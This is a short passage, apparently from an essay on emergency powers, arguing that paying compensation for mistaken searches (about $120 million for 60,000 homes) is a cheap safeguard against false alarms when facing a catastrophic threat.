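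For a sudden danger, the safeguards are weakest in the column on false alarms. A judge could remove the worst-supported names from the list of forty suspects within days, but nobody could check most of the searches in time. The remaining remedy is to pay people afterwards. Ackerman wants full compensation for innocent detainees, and a legislature could extend this to searches. At $2,000 for each of the 60,000 homes, the bill would be at most $120 million. That is very little to spend on stopping a method that could kill a billion people. Ministers who had to find the money would also have a reason to leave out streets where the evidence was weak.
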